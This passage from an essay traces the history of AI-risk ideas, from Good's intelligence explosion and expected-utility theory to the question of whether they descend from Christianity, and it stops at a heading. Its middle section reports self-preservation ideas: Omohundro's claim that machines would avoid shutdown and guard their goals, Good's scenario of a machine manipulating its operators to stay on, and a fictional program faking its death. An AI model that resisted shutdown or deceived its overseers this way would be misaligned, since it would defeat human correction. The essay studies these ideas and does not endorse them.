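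From Good onwards, we can trace the ideas through writers' wording. In 1974 Julius Lukasiewicz wrote that "the survival of man may depend on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine", which is Good's opening sentence with a "may" added. Vernor Vinge quoted Good at length in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He also quoted a recollection of von Neumann talking about "some essential singularity in the history of the race", though Vinge thought von Neumann was "still thinking of normal progress" rather than of superhuman minds. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, for instance by going to infinity.

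Vinge may be one of Muehlhauser's cases of independent discovery, even though he quoted Good in 1993. He said that the idea had come to him around the time of a 1982 conference on AI, and he published a magazine column about it in 1983. As a novelist, he kept returning to the practical problem of how to write a realistic story about people much cleverer than the author.

Yudkowsky's organisation, MIRI, credits the idea to Good. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, begins with Good's 1965 paper, as does MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*. But Yudkowsky recalled in about 2000 that he came across the idea as a teenager, on page 47 of a book by Vinge. The citations of Good need some care, because an institute that wants scientists to take it seriously has good reason to prefer a Bletchley Park statistician to a science fiction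 writer as its source. CSER's *Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future* also uses Good to introduce its founders' plan for a Cambridge centre on extinction risks, though it wrongly gives *New Scientist* as the place where his paper was published, instead of *Advances in Computers*.

### Does Good's argument need a religious premise?

Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". His argument then goes as follows:

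1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can, and therefore better machines than itself.
4. Those machines can design better ones still, and so on, in an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need to make, if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

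Good supports the first step with neuroscience. He treats the brain as "a complex communication and control system", counts about five billion neurons in the cortex, and expects electronic parts to work perhaps a million times faster. Someone could reject this step on religious grounds, and Turing had already answered what he called the theological objection, that thinking belongs to the immortal soul and so no machine can do it. The step is therefore easier for a materialist to accept than for many Christians.

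The second step is plainly true. The third follows if the first machine is about the best that people could have designed and something better is physically possible.

The fourth step has a gap. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of design ability, and each new machine scores 10 per cent more than the one that built it. After 25 generations the score is over 1,000. But if the gains halve each time, the scores run 100, 110, 115, 117.5 and so on, and never reach 120, even though every machine is still better than its maker, as Good says. The first three steps don't establish which series to expect, so they don't justify Good's claim that there would "unquestionably" be an explosion.

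A supporter of the religious-origins critique should press this point, because an inherited faith in endless ascent could have made the gap hard to see. That may have happened, but the image in the documents is a nuclear chain reaction, in which each event sets off more than one other. This image is also a poor guide, since a chain reaction stops when its fuel runs out or blows apart. Closing the gap would require evidence about how quickly design problems get harder, which theology can't provide.

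The fifth step is conditional, but people often omit the condition when they quote Good. He found it "curious" that hardly anyone outside science fiction raised the point. In Good (1962), he suggested that a selfish machine might refuse to design its own replacement. By 1965, his answer was that the machine could improve itself gradually instead.

Good uses religious language. His paper begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine", and later says that "probably Man will construct the deus ex machina in his own image". The first sentence sounds like a promise of salvation, and the second is a joke about Genesis, but none of the five steps depends on either. Good came from a Jewish family and didn't believe in God. According to Gizmodo, he gave God's existence a small positive probability, because no evidence can raise a probability that starts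 at zero. In a note about himself from the 1990s, he said that "survival" in his opening sentence should perhaps be "extinction".

Good's forecasts of dates were also bad, though the five steps contain no dates. In 1959 he expected a really useful artificial brain in 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or between 1972 and 1989. A later version of Vinge's essay, *Technological Singularity*, includes Good's prediction that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not within the twentieth century.

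### Rational choice and its failures

Good's paper also multiplies a huge value by a small probability, a way of reasoning that critics associate with the rationalists. An economist had estimated that John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100 billion to the world. Good valued an ultraintelligent machine at a "megakeynes", a million times as much, and calculated that even a tiny chance of success would justify spending a thousandth of a keynes on building one. He added that "the sign is uncertain", since the machine might help the human race to survive indefinitely or might make us redundant.

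The rule behind this is to maximise expected utility. You multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results:

> expected utility = *p*₁*u*₁ + *p*₂*u*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*u*ₙ

Gamblers and mathematicians had used versions of expected utility for centuries. Von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave it a new foundation in the 1940s because their theory of games included players who choose moves at random, and such players need a way to value gambles. They proved that if your preferences between gambles meet four conditions, you choose as if you were maximising expected utility. The conditions are that you can compare any two gambles; that if you prefer A to B and B to C, you prefer A to C; that no outcome is so good or so bad that no odds can compensate for it; and that mixing the same third possibility into two gambles doesn't change which of them you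 prefer.

The third condition of the theorem that rationalists rely on excludes the infinite reward of heaven in Pascal's wager.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage derived both the probabilities and the utilities from a person's preferences, in an attempt to put statistics on a firmer footing. The physicist E. T. Jaynes came from another direction. He wanted to explain how physicists can predict the behaviour of a gas when they know so little about its molecules, and he came to see probability theory as an extension of logic to incomplete information. Bayes's theorem tells you how to update such probabilities when evidence arrives. (Thomas Bayes was a Presbyterian minister, but none of these men got to the theorem through his sermons.)

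Good's 1965 paper on the intelligence explosion already cites Jaynes and defines rationality as maximising expected utility. Yudkowsky has been open about his own debt to Jaynes. In a 2008 post, he recalled lending Jaynes's book to a friend, who said it was as if Jaynes were a thousand-year-old vampire. But the link between rational choice and AI did not depend on LessWrong. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* says that AI researchers in general have tied their criterion of intelligence to "statistical and economic notions of rationality".

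The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky studied how people depart from these standards. Their work began around 1970 with the finding that trained researchers trusted small samples far too much. In a later experiment, they asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The second group gave the higher probability because the added detail made the story more believable, even though it also made the story less likely. Every case of an invasion followed by a break is also a case of a break.

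Yudkowsky retold this experiment in a 2008 book chapter about biases in thinking about global catastrophes, so the borrowing is certain. It is awkward for an apocalyptic movement, because the experiment gives people reason to be suspicious of vivid stories about the end of the world, including those that Yudkowsky and Alexander have published since.

### Why a machine might not want what we want

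In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro applied economists' theory of rational choice to machines that improve themselves, explicitly appealing to the expected utility theorem. He derived the now familiar claim that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to gather resources and avoid shutdown. He also argued that the machine would protect its goal from change.

Bostrom's paper *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) named this claim the instrumental convergence thesis. It also gave the name "orthogonality thesis" to the claim that capability doesn't guarantee good goals. Bostrom credits Omohundro with the earlier work on convergence. He relates orthogonality to David Hume's view that reason alone can't tell you what to want, but says his thesis doesn't require Hume to be right.

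Both ideas have precursors on Muehlhauser's timeline. In 1970 Good explained why "switch off the power" might not work. The machine could recommend who should operate it, ensure they were well paid, replace them with robots, and have its opponents mocked as "Ludditeniks" and later imprisoned. In Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P1* (1977), a program protects itself, gathers resources and fakes its death to grow in secret. No document seems to connect the novel with Omohundro's paper, so the novel is evidence that people can reach the idea independently, not that Omohundro took it from Ryan.

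The orthogonality thesis fits the religious-origins critique particularly badly. Plato thought that nobody who really knew the good would do wrong, and Christian theologians taught that perfect knowledge and perfect goodness belong together in God. The young Yudkowsky similarly assumed that a superintelligence would be good, and he lost his enthusiasm for building one when he stopped believing this.

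### People who don't exist yet

Accounts of the moral weight of future people usually start with Henry Sidgwick's *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). Sidgwick asked what utilitarianism, the view that we should produce as much happiness as possible, commits a person to. He concluded that "the time at which a man exists cannot affect the value of his happiness". A utilitarian should therefore care about future people as much as about the living, except that we are less certain how our actions will affect future people.

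At the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the bigger difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger, because the survivors of the first could rebuild and civilisation might last for a very long time. The philosopher Toby Ord, who studied under Parfit at Oxford and helped to found effective altruism, discusses the passage in *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk.

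Religion played a larger part in these two lives than in most of the others. Sidgwick resigned a Cambridge fellowship in 1869 because he could no longer subscribe to the doctrines of the Church of England, and he spent years investigating ghosts and mediums, hoping to find evidence of an afterlife. Parfit's parents were doctors who went to China to work in mission hospitals, and as a small boy he wanted to be a monk. Both men kept some of the seriousness of their lost faith. But Parfit believed that religion had "prevented the free development of moral reasoning", and he hoped for progress in ethics because so few people had yet studied it without God. A critic could still call his confidence in the long future a remnant of Christian hope, but the argument about the two wars requires only that the future might be long and would probably be worth having.

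### Four sources of a style

The rationalists also share a manner, which Eric Raymond, a programmer best known for his writing on open-source software, traces to four sources. Raymond is about twenty years older than Yudkowsky and read many of the same books before him. He checked his account with Yudkowsky.

One is general semantics, a system for clearer thinking that the Polish-American engineer Alfred Korzybski set out in 1933. Rationalists constantly repeat its best-known maxim, that the map is not the territory, meaning that we shouldn't confuse descriptions of things with the things themselves. Raymond calls Korzybski's own book an endless slog through mud. Yudkowsky got the maxim from a popular book by S. I. Hayakawa.

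Analytic philosophy is another source, although Yudkowsky told Raymond that he hadn't read the classic papers by Peirce and Quine and had picked up their ideas second-hand. The ambition to train people to think better came from science fiction. In Robert Heinlein's story *Gulf* (1949), a secret society trains its members to think faster and more clearly, and the teenage Raymond wanted to join. Yudkowsky preferred A. E. van Vogt's *The World of Null-A*, whose hero has trained in general semantics.

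The last of the rationalists' acknowledged sources is a religion, but it is Zen Buddhism rather than Christianity. Raymond values Zen for loosening people's attachment to their own words, and Yudkowsky imitates its style in places, as in "If you speak overmuch of the Way you will not attain it."

Raymond says he isn't explaining transhumanism, and his four sources don't explain anyone's views about AI. He was also writing for rationalists about a movement he admires. He calls it a "reformation", a word with religious associations, although he traces its roots to pulp magazines.

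Yudkowsky endorsed the history as a whole but rejected part of the philosophy Raymond attributed to him, which was Peirce's view that a claim's meaning lies in the observations it predicts. Yudkowsky replied that galaxies go on existing after the expansion of the universe carries them out of sight, and that saying so is meaningful even though nobody could ever observe it. Raymond didn't accept this answer. They could still disagree about what Yudkowsky had absorbed from the surrounding culture even when they agreed about which books he had read.

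When someone says that an idea came from a particular book, we can check the book, the date and the wording. Yudkowsky's statements are more believable because they aren't flattering. Someone inventing a pedigree would have named Quine and left out van Vogt. But people are poor witnesses to what they took for granted before they started reading. Yudkowsky grew up in an Orthodox Jewish family, and we can't learn from a list of his favourite books whether that made a world-changing future easier for him to imagine. His account of page 47 also describes more than the source of an idea, because he says that he knew, as he read it, how he would spend the rest of his life. Many people have described religious conversions in much the same way, but quite a few scientists have also described their first chemistry set like that.

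### Where the paper trail is weaker

The hopes are harder to trace than the argument. One can look for the first person to say that a machine could design a better machine. But the hope of living forever among the stars has no chain of reasoning to follow, and people wanted something like it long before there were computers.

An essay in Palladium on AI's supposed cosmic destiny shows the scale of these hopes. In 2019 Altman said that OpenAI might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe". The light cone is everything that a signal leaving Earth now could ever reach. The phrase draws on the idea of a singleton, a single power that controls everything within its reach and could spread its values through space at nearly the speed of light. The essay also cites Yudkowsky's 1996 claim that reaching the singularity as fast as possible is the interim meaning of life, which doesn't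 follow from any theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

A *Palladium* essayist traces the singleton to science fiction and to an Enlightenment dream of one rational world-state that would use science to create an immortal utopia. He then argues against it in theological terms, saying that God seems to hate singletons and comparing them to the tower of Babel. Because he opposes the idea, his religious language isn't evidence about where it came from. But Moravec and Kurzweil used religious language about their own hopes, and Good toyed with it.

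A defender of the critique could point to a link through the Irish crystallographer J. D. Bernal. In his short 1929 book *The World, the Flesh and the Devil*, he predicted colonies in space, brains living on in mechanical bodies, and a humanity that might finally turn into light. The title is a phrase from the Book of Common Prayer. Arthur C. Clarke greatly admired the book, and Geraci names Clarke among the writers who influenced Moravec. Bernal had been a devout Catholic as a boy, but he was a Communist by the time he wrote the book, and he meant it as science.

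## Would these ideas exist without Christianity?

Bernal had lost his Catholic faith by the time he wrote about the future, but others in the history of these ideas kept theirs. A defender of the critique can argue that the secular account doesn't go back far enough, and that the engineers' ideas can be traced to a clergyman.

Nobody can rerun European history without Christianity to see whether people would still worry about AI. But we can trace the sources further back and check whether each writer borrowed from an earlier one or only came later. We can also ask whether people raised outside Christianity believe the same things.

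### A librarian who wanted to raise the dead

Nikolai Fedorov, a Moscow librarian who died in 1903, was a devout Orthodox Christian. He believed that humanity's "common task" was to bring every dead person back to life by scientific means, rather than wait for the general resurrection as other Christians did. He thought people would also have to settle other planets, because the Earth couldn't hold everyone who had ever lived. Historians treat him as the founder of Russian cosmism.

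Fedorov described resurrecting the dead as a duty that sons owe to their fathers, and Kurzweil hopes to bring back his own father. The similarity is unusual enough to suggest that Kurzweil's idea descends from Fedorov's. But Moravec published his version of digital resurrection in 1988, before the first book-length selection of Fedorov's work in English came out in 1990. Kurzweil also misses his father, which is a simpler explanation for his hope.

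Fedorov did influence some people. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who later worked out the mathematics of space rockets, read as a teenager in the library where Fedorov worked, and Fedorov found books for him. Tsiolkovsky said they never discussed space, so Fedorov may have helped him more as a librarian than as a cosmist. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel took the word "cosmism" from the Russians for his *Cosmist Manifesto* (2010), and his version is the C in TESCREAL. Fedorov therefore gave some of today's optimists a name and perhaps part of an outlook. But he didn't write about machines that outthink people, and the argument that such machines could kill us doesn't draw on his ideas.

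### A Jesuit, an atheist and a word

Teilhard de Chardin has a stronger claim to influence. Moynihan describes him as a stretcher-bearer in the First World War, watching the moon rise over the trenches and reflecting that the Earth would one day be just as white and dead. Teilhard believed that mind could survive this if it left the human body in time. Moynihan sees almost the same story among today's accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible and who talk about thermodynamics instead of mystical self-surrender. He shows a resemblance, but not that any accelerationist got the story from Teilhard.

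Some people in technology did read Teilhard. In 1995 *Wired* ran an article that presented him as a prophet of the internet. In *The Physics of Immortality* (1994), the physicist Frank Tipler borrowed Teilhard's name for the goal of history, the Omega Point, and argued that computers near the end of a collapsing universe would simulate everyone who had ever lived. Teilhard, a Jesuit, thus had a documented influence on a theory of digital resurrection, though Moravec had published his own theory six years earlier. Like Fedorov's influence, Teilhard's led to a hope rather than a warning.

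Julian Huxley was Teilhard's friend and wrote an admiring introduction to the English translation of his main book. Critics often cite two of Huxley's works. In *Religion Without Revelation* (1927), he argued that religious feeling could survive without God. In an essay thirty years later, he used "transhumanism" for the belief that humanity could transcend itself. The critics have a strong case here, because Huxley openly wanted a new religion and his transhumanism was part of it.

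It is less clear how much of this reached anyone who works on AI. Huxley's essay is about health, education and unexplored human abilities, and it doesn't mention uploaded minds or superintelligent machines. In his introduction to Teilhard's work, he also declined to accept his friend's views on the supernatural. The transhumanists of around 1990 used the same word as Huxley, but that doesn't prove they shared his reasons. Dante had coined a related Christian term, *trasumanar*, centuries earlier to describe passing beyond the human condition in Paradise.

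### Two ministers and a theorem

Thomas Bayes died in 1761 without publishing the essay on probability that contains the rationalists' favourite theorem. His friend Richard Price, another minister outside the Church of England, edited it and sent it to the Royal Society. In his covering letter, Price wrote that the essay could help to show that the world follows fixed laws, and so support the argument from design for God's existence. Price was also a millenarian in the strict sense, and preached that human progress was leading towards the millennium.

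But the theorem doesn't depend on Price's purpose. Let *H* be a hypothesis and *E* a piece of evidence. The probability that both are true is the probability of *H* times the probability of *E* if *H* is true. It is also the probability of *E* times the probability of *H* if *E* is true. Setting these equal and dividing by the probability of *E* gives

> *P*(*H* | *E*) = *P*(*E* | *H*) × *P*(*H*) ÷ *P*(*E*)

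where the upright line means "if". An atheist can check every step.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace reached the same way of reasoning independently in 1774, eleven years after the Royal Society received Price's letter. His independent discovery is about the best evidence we can get of what would have happened without Bayes and Price. We would probably still have had the theorem, only slightly later and under Laplace's name.

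### The golem and Yudkowsky's childhood

A golem is a human figure, usually made of clay, that someone brings to life with holy words. In the Talmud, a rabbi creates a man and sends him to a colleague. The colleague speaks to the creature, gets no answer, and tells it to return to dust. In a version that a Christian writer recorded in 1674, the golem grows bigger every day. Its maker can stop it by rubbing a letter off its forehead, which changes the Hebrew word for "truth" into the word for "dead", but by the time he decides to do this, he can't reach its forehead. He orders the golem to take off his boots and rubs out the letter when it bends down, but the clay falls on him and crushes him.

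The golem legend resembles the worry about losing control of AI more closely than anything in Revelation does. An obedient servant becomes too powerful, and its maker waits too long to use the off switch safely. But the legend is Jewish, so the resemblance can't show that the worry is Christian.

It is also hard to show that the golem legend influenced anyone's argument. In *God & Golem, Inc.*, Norbert Wiener called the machine the modern counterpart of the golem of Prague, but he had published his warning about machines four years earlier using other stories. His family was Jewish, but he didn't learn this until he was a teenager. Čapek, who lived in Prague, said he realised only after finishing *R.U.R.* that he had written a golem story. He may have absorbed the legend without noticing, or any story about artificial servants may end up resembling it.

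Yudkowsky's Orthodox Jewish upbringing is more directly relevant. Observant Jews praise God three times a day as the one who revives the dead, and a well-known statement of faith based on Maimonides affirms that the Messiah will come even if he delays. A child in such a family would hear about resurrection and a transformed world long before he read Vernor Vinge. This quite plausibly made it easier for the young Yudkowsky to believe in the singularity.

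The evidence makes it little more than plausible that Yudkowsky's religious upbringing shaped his ideas about AI. When he wrote about his upbringing in 2007, he used it to illustrate how people protect their beliefs, recalling that he had been free to question his religion as long as his doubts never succeeded. He didn't credit it with any of his ideas about AI. His upbringing would explain his early hope better than his later fear, because the Messiah is good news. And many thousands of people have had the same upbringing without taking any interest in superintelligence.

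A critic can widen the claim from "Christian" to "Judaeo-Christian", as Geraci does, or say that American Jews absorb Christian ideas from their neighbours. Both are reasonable, but each makes the claim cover more people, so it explains less well why these particular people worry about AI when most others don't.

### When everything has a Christian ancestor

Almost everyone with European ancestors probably descends from Charlemagne. Someone born today has two parents, four grandparents and, forty generations back, more than a trillion places in the family tree. That is many times the number of people who have ever lived, so the same people must fill many places, and anyone from that period with a lasting line of descendants appears in nearly every European's tree. The descent from Charlemagne is real, but because nearly all Europeans share it, it can't explain why one person has red hair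 and another doesn't.

Other European ideas have similar origins. Moynihan writes that because monotheism did so much to shape European thought, it "unavoidably echoes in the outlooks of secular individuals today". If the echo is unavoidable, critics were certain to find it in talk about AI. The founder of genetics was an Augustinian friar. Universities, hospitals and the campaign against slavery all have Christian roots, and so does most of the moral language that critics use against Silicon Valley. Moynihan also points out that people who scorn "secular religions" often assume their own position is free of theology.

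In Europe, a Christian ancestor is weak evidence that an idea depends on Christianity, because ideas that don't depend on it commonly have Christian ancestors too. Suppose a critic thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that an idea depends on Christianity, meaning that nobody would have had it otherwise. The critic then discovers that the idea has a Christian ancestor, as every idea that depends on Christianity does. If 98 per cent of other European ideas also have one, then by Bayes's theorem the discovery raises the probability from 20 per cent to about 20.3 per cent. If only 10 per cent of the others did, the probability would rise to about 71 per cent.

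Critics can avoid this problem by looking outside Europe. If an idea appears where Christianity hadn't arrived, it doesn't depend on Christianity. This is true of at least one part of the AI story, the idea that things people made could turn on them. The Moche, who lived on the coast of Peru many centuries before Columbus, painted weapons and clothing that grow arms and legs and attack people. In the *Popol Vuh*, a sacred book of the K'iche' Maya, cooking pots and grinding stones turn on the people who have used them. The K'iche' wrote their version down after the Spanish conquest, so missionaries might have influenced it, but they couldn't have influenced the Moche.

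The fear that our tools will turn on us is older than Christianity and also appears outside it. This doesn't show that someone outside Europe would have thought of an intelligence explosion. Good's argument about machines that design better machines draws on twentieth-century computing and nuclear physics, which developed in countries with a Christian past. Some historians claim that modern science itself needed Christianity. If so, the idea of AI risk is Christian only in the sense that all products of modern science are, including penicillin.

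### Robots in Japan and India

The claim that these ideas descend from Christianity could be about who invented them or about who finds them believable. If it is only about invention, we can't test it by looking at who holds the ideas today, just as we can't learn where algebra came from by looking at the religion of people who use it. But critics usually mean that a Christian background still makes the ideas attractive. If so, people without that background should be less drawn to them.

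Geraci made this comparison with Japan, arguing in a 2010 article that Japanese people welcome robots because in Shinto, *kami*, or sacred power, can be in made things as well as in trees and rivers. Minoru Asada, a robotics professor at Osaka, told an interviewer that people in Japan think everything has a soul, even a glass or a wall. When factories first installed industrial robots, Shinto priests sometimes performed rituals for the machines, and workers brought them flowers. In 1928, some Japanese people prayed to a golden automaton that Makoto Nishimura had built for Emperor Hirohito's accession celebrations.

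The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the buddha-nature, or potential for buddhahood, within them. Geraci treats this remark cautiously because Mori thinks the buddha-nature is in everything and has said we can't be sure a robot will ever be conscious. Geraci finds no Japanese authors promising to upload people's minds into heaven, and he concludes that different religions produce different stories about robots.

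These examples mostly concern whether people like having robots around, not whether a superintelligent machine could kill everyone. Japan also had labour shortages, a huge electronics industry and a friendly robot hero in *Astro Boy*, any of which could explain a warm welcome. Japanese tradition isn't uniformly warm, either. In one medieval tale, old household tools acquire spirits, take bloody revenge after their owners throw them out, and eventually become Buddhists.

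The comparison also makes religious influence very hard to disprove. Geraci cites Ian Reader, a scholar of Japanese religion, who says people in Japan absorb religious ideas without recognising them as religious. If so, a Japanese engineer's denial that Shinto matters to him doesn't count as evidence, and neither does Yudkowsky's denial that religion shaped his ideas. Geraci admitted the work on Japan was a first step and needed considerably more data.

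Geraci wrote in 2010 that "we have no idea" how India's religions might affect its robotics, and he later went there to find out. His book *Temples of Modernity* (2018) describes Indian scientists and engineers taking part in Ayudha Puja, a Hindu festival honouring tools and machines. He also reported that transhumanist ideas had begun to reach some Indians in science and technology. This is a difficulty for a strict version of the claim that such ideas descend from Christianity, although these Indians could have got them from American books.

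Geraci's next book, *Futures of Artificial Intelligence*, compares India with the United States. *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity*, an extract from the book, still traces the American hopes to ancient Jewish and Christian texts, but it explains part of the apocalyptic pattern by ordinary psychology. Geraci says that everyone has a bias towards bad news, so people predictably see evil as winning, and that everyone's alarm fades over time, which helps believers stay optimistic. If these tendencies are universal, at least part of the pattern would appear without Christianity.

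Geraci's account of the Cold War also gives a reason to treat hope and fear separately. He writes that many American Christians thought the Kingdom of God required, and even justified, a world-ending conflict. The same fear of nuclear war appeared in popular culture and science without that consolation, so secular Americans didn't need a theology to be afraid of the bomb.

### What AI researchers expect, by region

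In a 2016 survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, 352 AI researchers who had published at two leading conferences estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Those who had taken their first degree in Asia gave a 50% chance of this happening within about 30 years, compared with about 74 years for those who had studied in North America.

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. The Asian-educated group again expected such machines sooner, by 11 years compared with everyone else. The survey also asked how good or bad the long-run results would be, and, as a separate question, how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. These are the median answers:

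| Median probability (2023) | First degree in Asia | First degree in North America |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction or similarly severe loss of power | 10% | 5% |
| Extremely bad long-run outcome | 5% | 5% |
| Extremely good long-run outcome | 15% | 10% |

No North American figure is higher than its Asian counterpart, and the Asian figures are higher for both extinction and extremely good outcomes. The reverse ought to be true if a Christian culture made people expect a machine paradise or apocalypse.

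This counts against the descent claim, but not by much. The gap on extinction could be smaller than it looks. Most people answer such questions in round numbers, and between 41 and 51 per cent of the whole sample, depending on the wording, gave an answer of at least 10 per cent. When a group is so evenly split, a few people can move its median from 5 to 10 per cent. There was also no gap on the "extremely bad" question, which is another reason for caution.

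A first degree in Asia is also a poor proxy for religion. The category includes China, India, Iran and Israel, as well as South Korea, where more than a quarter of the population is Christian. Many of these researchers later studied or worked in the West, and all of them had published at the same international venues, where they would have encountered the same arguments about AI. Someone who grew up during China's boom might also expect rapid change because they had lived through it. Grace and colleagues compared respondents by region, seniority and type of employer, but not by religion.

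How much researchers had thought about the question mattered about as much as where they had studied. Those who had thought about it a lot gave extinction a median probability of 9 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for those who had thought about it little. This might mean that the arguments are persuasive, or that worried people spend more time thinking about them.

AI Impacts published its fourth survey in September 2026, although the researchers had answered it in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, invitations went to nearly 20,000 addresses, and the final analysis covered 1,580 people. The median probability of extinction or a comparable loss of power was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023, and the mean was 18.3 per cent. Portfolio gives only combined results for all the researchers, so we can't tell from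 them whether the gap between regions has lasted. But the overall median rose in 14 months by as much as the 2023 gap between Asia and North America. The religious background of AI researchers can hardly have changed much in that time, so a difference of this size clearly doesn't need a religious explanation.

The wording of a question can matter even more. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3 per cent of the researchers it surveyed were most worried about out-of-control AI threatening human existence, compared with 11 per cent for malicious use and 9 per cent for misinformation. Portfolio notes that the two results are compatible, since someone can take a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe seriously and still name another problem first. Anyone comparing countries or religions therefore has to ask everyone exactly the same question.

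### Chinese scientists who warn of extinction

Some of the people who warn most seriously about AI are Chinese. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signers included Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu who now works at Tsinghua University, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Zeng told the UN Security Council that summer that AI carried a risk of human extinction because people hadn't yet found a way to protect themselves from AI exploiting human weaknesses.

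In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and jointly warned that AI might pose catastrophic or even existential risks within our lifetimes. They proposed limits on AI, including that no system should copy or improve itself without human approval. Andrew Yao, who won computer science's highest honour and teaches at Tsinghua, signed the statement along with Geoffrey Hinton. The scientists compared the problem to the Cold War, when contacts between Soviet and American researchers helped prevent a nuclear catastrophe.

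This is good evidence that people can find the argument convincing without a Christian upbringing, but not that they would have invented it, because these scientists read the same papers as their Western colleagues and wrote the Beijing statement with them. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* has also been available in Chinese for about a decade. A critic could compare the idea's spread to that of Christianity, which also reached China in translation. But missionaries won converts partly by teaching people a new view of the world, whereas Yao had already spent his career on the theory of computation when he first signed a statement about extinction.

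### Believers, former believers and LessWrong

The most direct test would compare people in one country, with similar jobs and educations, who grew up in different religions. LessWrong's community surveys come close, because some asked about both respondents' own religious views and their families' religion. The surveys of the early 2010s had about 1,000 to 1,600 respondents. The great majority described themselves as atheists or agnostics, though many came from Christian families.

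By itself, this is very weak evidence, since most Americans of that age came from Christian families whether or not they read LessWrong. If a Christian upbringing made people receptive to these ideas, respondents from Christian families should have rated the risk from AI higher than those from atheist, Jewish or Hindu families. A critic could check this, because the organisers released much of the data. Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret, however, because people who were receptive to the ideas for religious reasons would be more likely to join LessWrong, and those who weren't receptive wouldn't be there to answer.

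In the early years of the same surveys, more people chose an engineered pandemic than a hostile AI as the catastrophe most likely to kill most of humanity before 2100. That result is a little easier to explain if the community's members were interested in threats to human survival generally than if the community formed around a machine god.

Polls of the general public could also help, but only if they ask specifically about extinction by AI and record the religion in which people grew up. The critique is mainly about former believers and the children of believers, who now tell pollsters that they have no religion, so asking only about current religion would miss them. Asking about general unease with AI would also be inadequate, because a churchgoer may dislike chatbots for reasons unrelated to the end of the world.

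In a 2022 Pew Research Center survey, about four in ten American adults said that humanity was living in the end times. They were somewhat less likely than other Americans to call climate change a very serious problem. Politics probably explains much of this difference, since conservative Protestants are more likely to hold both views. But the result suggests that people can believe the end is near and remain calm about a secular forecast of disaster, perhaps because they believe they already know how the world will end.

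## What does it mean to call a modern idea secularized religion?

To call a modern idea secularized religion is to say that it began as a religious idea and is still essentially one, but without God. Critics of AI inherited this type of claim, often without knowing it, from a mid-twentieth-century argument among German-speaking philosophers about politics and progress.

"Secularization" also has a plainer sense, in which fewer people go to church and religion matters less in public life. In *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age*, Blumenberg (1983; German original 1966) accepts that sense but objects to sentences of the form "B is the secularized A" that are meant to explain where B came from. He collected dozens of them from other scholars, whom he did not name, including claims that academic exams are a secularized Last Judgement and that the dandy is a secular descendant of the Christian saints.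 Blumenberg thought such sentences had become so common that readers no longer noticed how daring they were.

### Schmitt, Löwith and Voegelin

Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who later joined the Nazi party, wrote in 1922 that all the significant concepts of the modern theory of the state are secularized theological concepts. His best-known example is the state of emergency, which he compared to a miracle because the sovereign suspends the constitution as God suspends the laws of nature. Schmitt meant both that the political concepts had come from theology (a descent claim) and that they still worked in the same way (a resemblance claim). He didn't mean to discredit the state, since he wanted a strong sovereign and the likeness to God suited that aim.

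Karl Löwith, a philosopher of Jewish descent who had left Nazi Germany, turned the idea into a criticism in *Meaning in History* (1949). Writers such as Condorcet, Hegel, Marx and Comte thought that history as a whole was moving towards something better and that even its dark ages prepared for the next step. Löwith argued that this belief was Christian providence with God removed. The Greeks and Romans had seen a recurring cycle of growth and decay, while Jews and Christians introduced a single history that begins with creation and ends in a final fulfilment. Löwith concluded that modern believers in progress, however much they disliked religion, could only have got their single, forward-moving history from this Jewish and Christian view.

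He sympathized with the Stoics and their idea of an eternal cosmos, and he wasn't urging people to return to Christianity. He thought the modern mind was confused because it saw "with one eye of faith and the other of reason".

The political philosopher Eric Voegelin made a more aggressive charge in *The New Science of Politics* (1952). He argued that Christianity places the fulfilment of history beyond this world, while modern movements try to bring it about within the world through human effort. He called this "immanentizing" the eschaton, a Greek word for "last thing". He traced it to Joachim of Fiore, who had divided history into ages of the Father, the Son and the Spirit, and he found it in liberals, communists and Nazis alike. He also called these movements Gnostic, after ancient sects who regarded the world as the botched work of a lesser god and hoped to escape it through special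 knowledge. American conservatives later turned his phrase into a slogan, and Gilman borrowed it for the title of his article about AI.

Griffioen (2020), in *Contested Modernity*, explains why such arguments appealed to Germans after the war. People wanted to know what had gone wrong. If modern politics was a corrupted form of Christianity, the cure might be to recover the uncorrupted form. Löwith's formula spread quickly among theologians and conservatives, many of whom, unlike him, wanted a return to faith.

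### Blumenberg's reply

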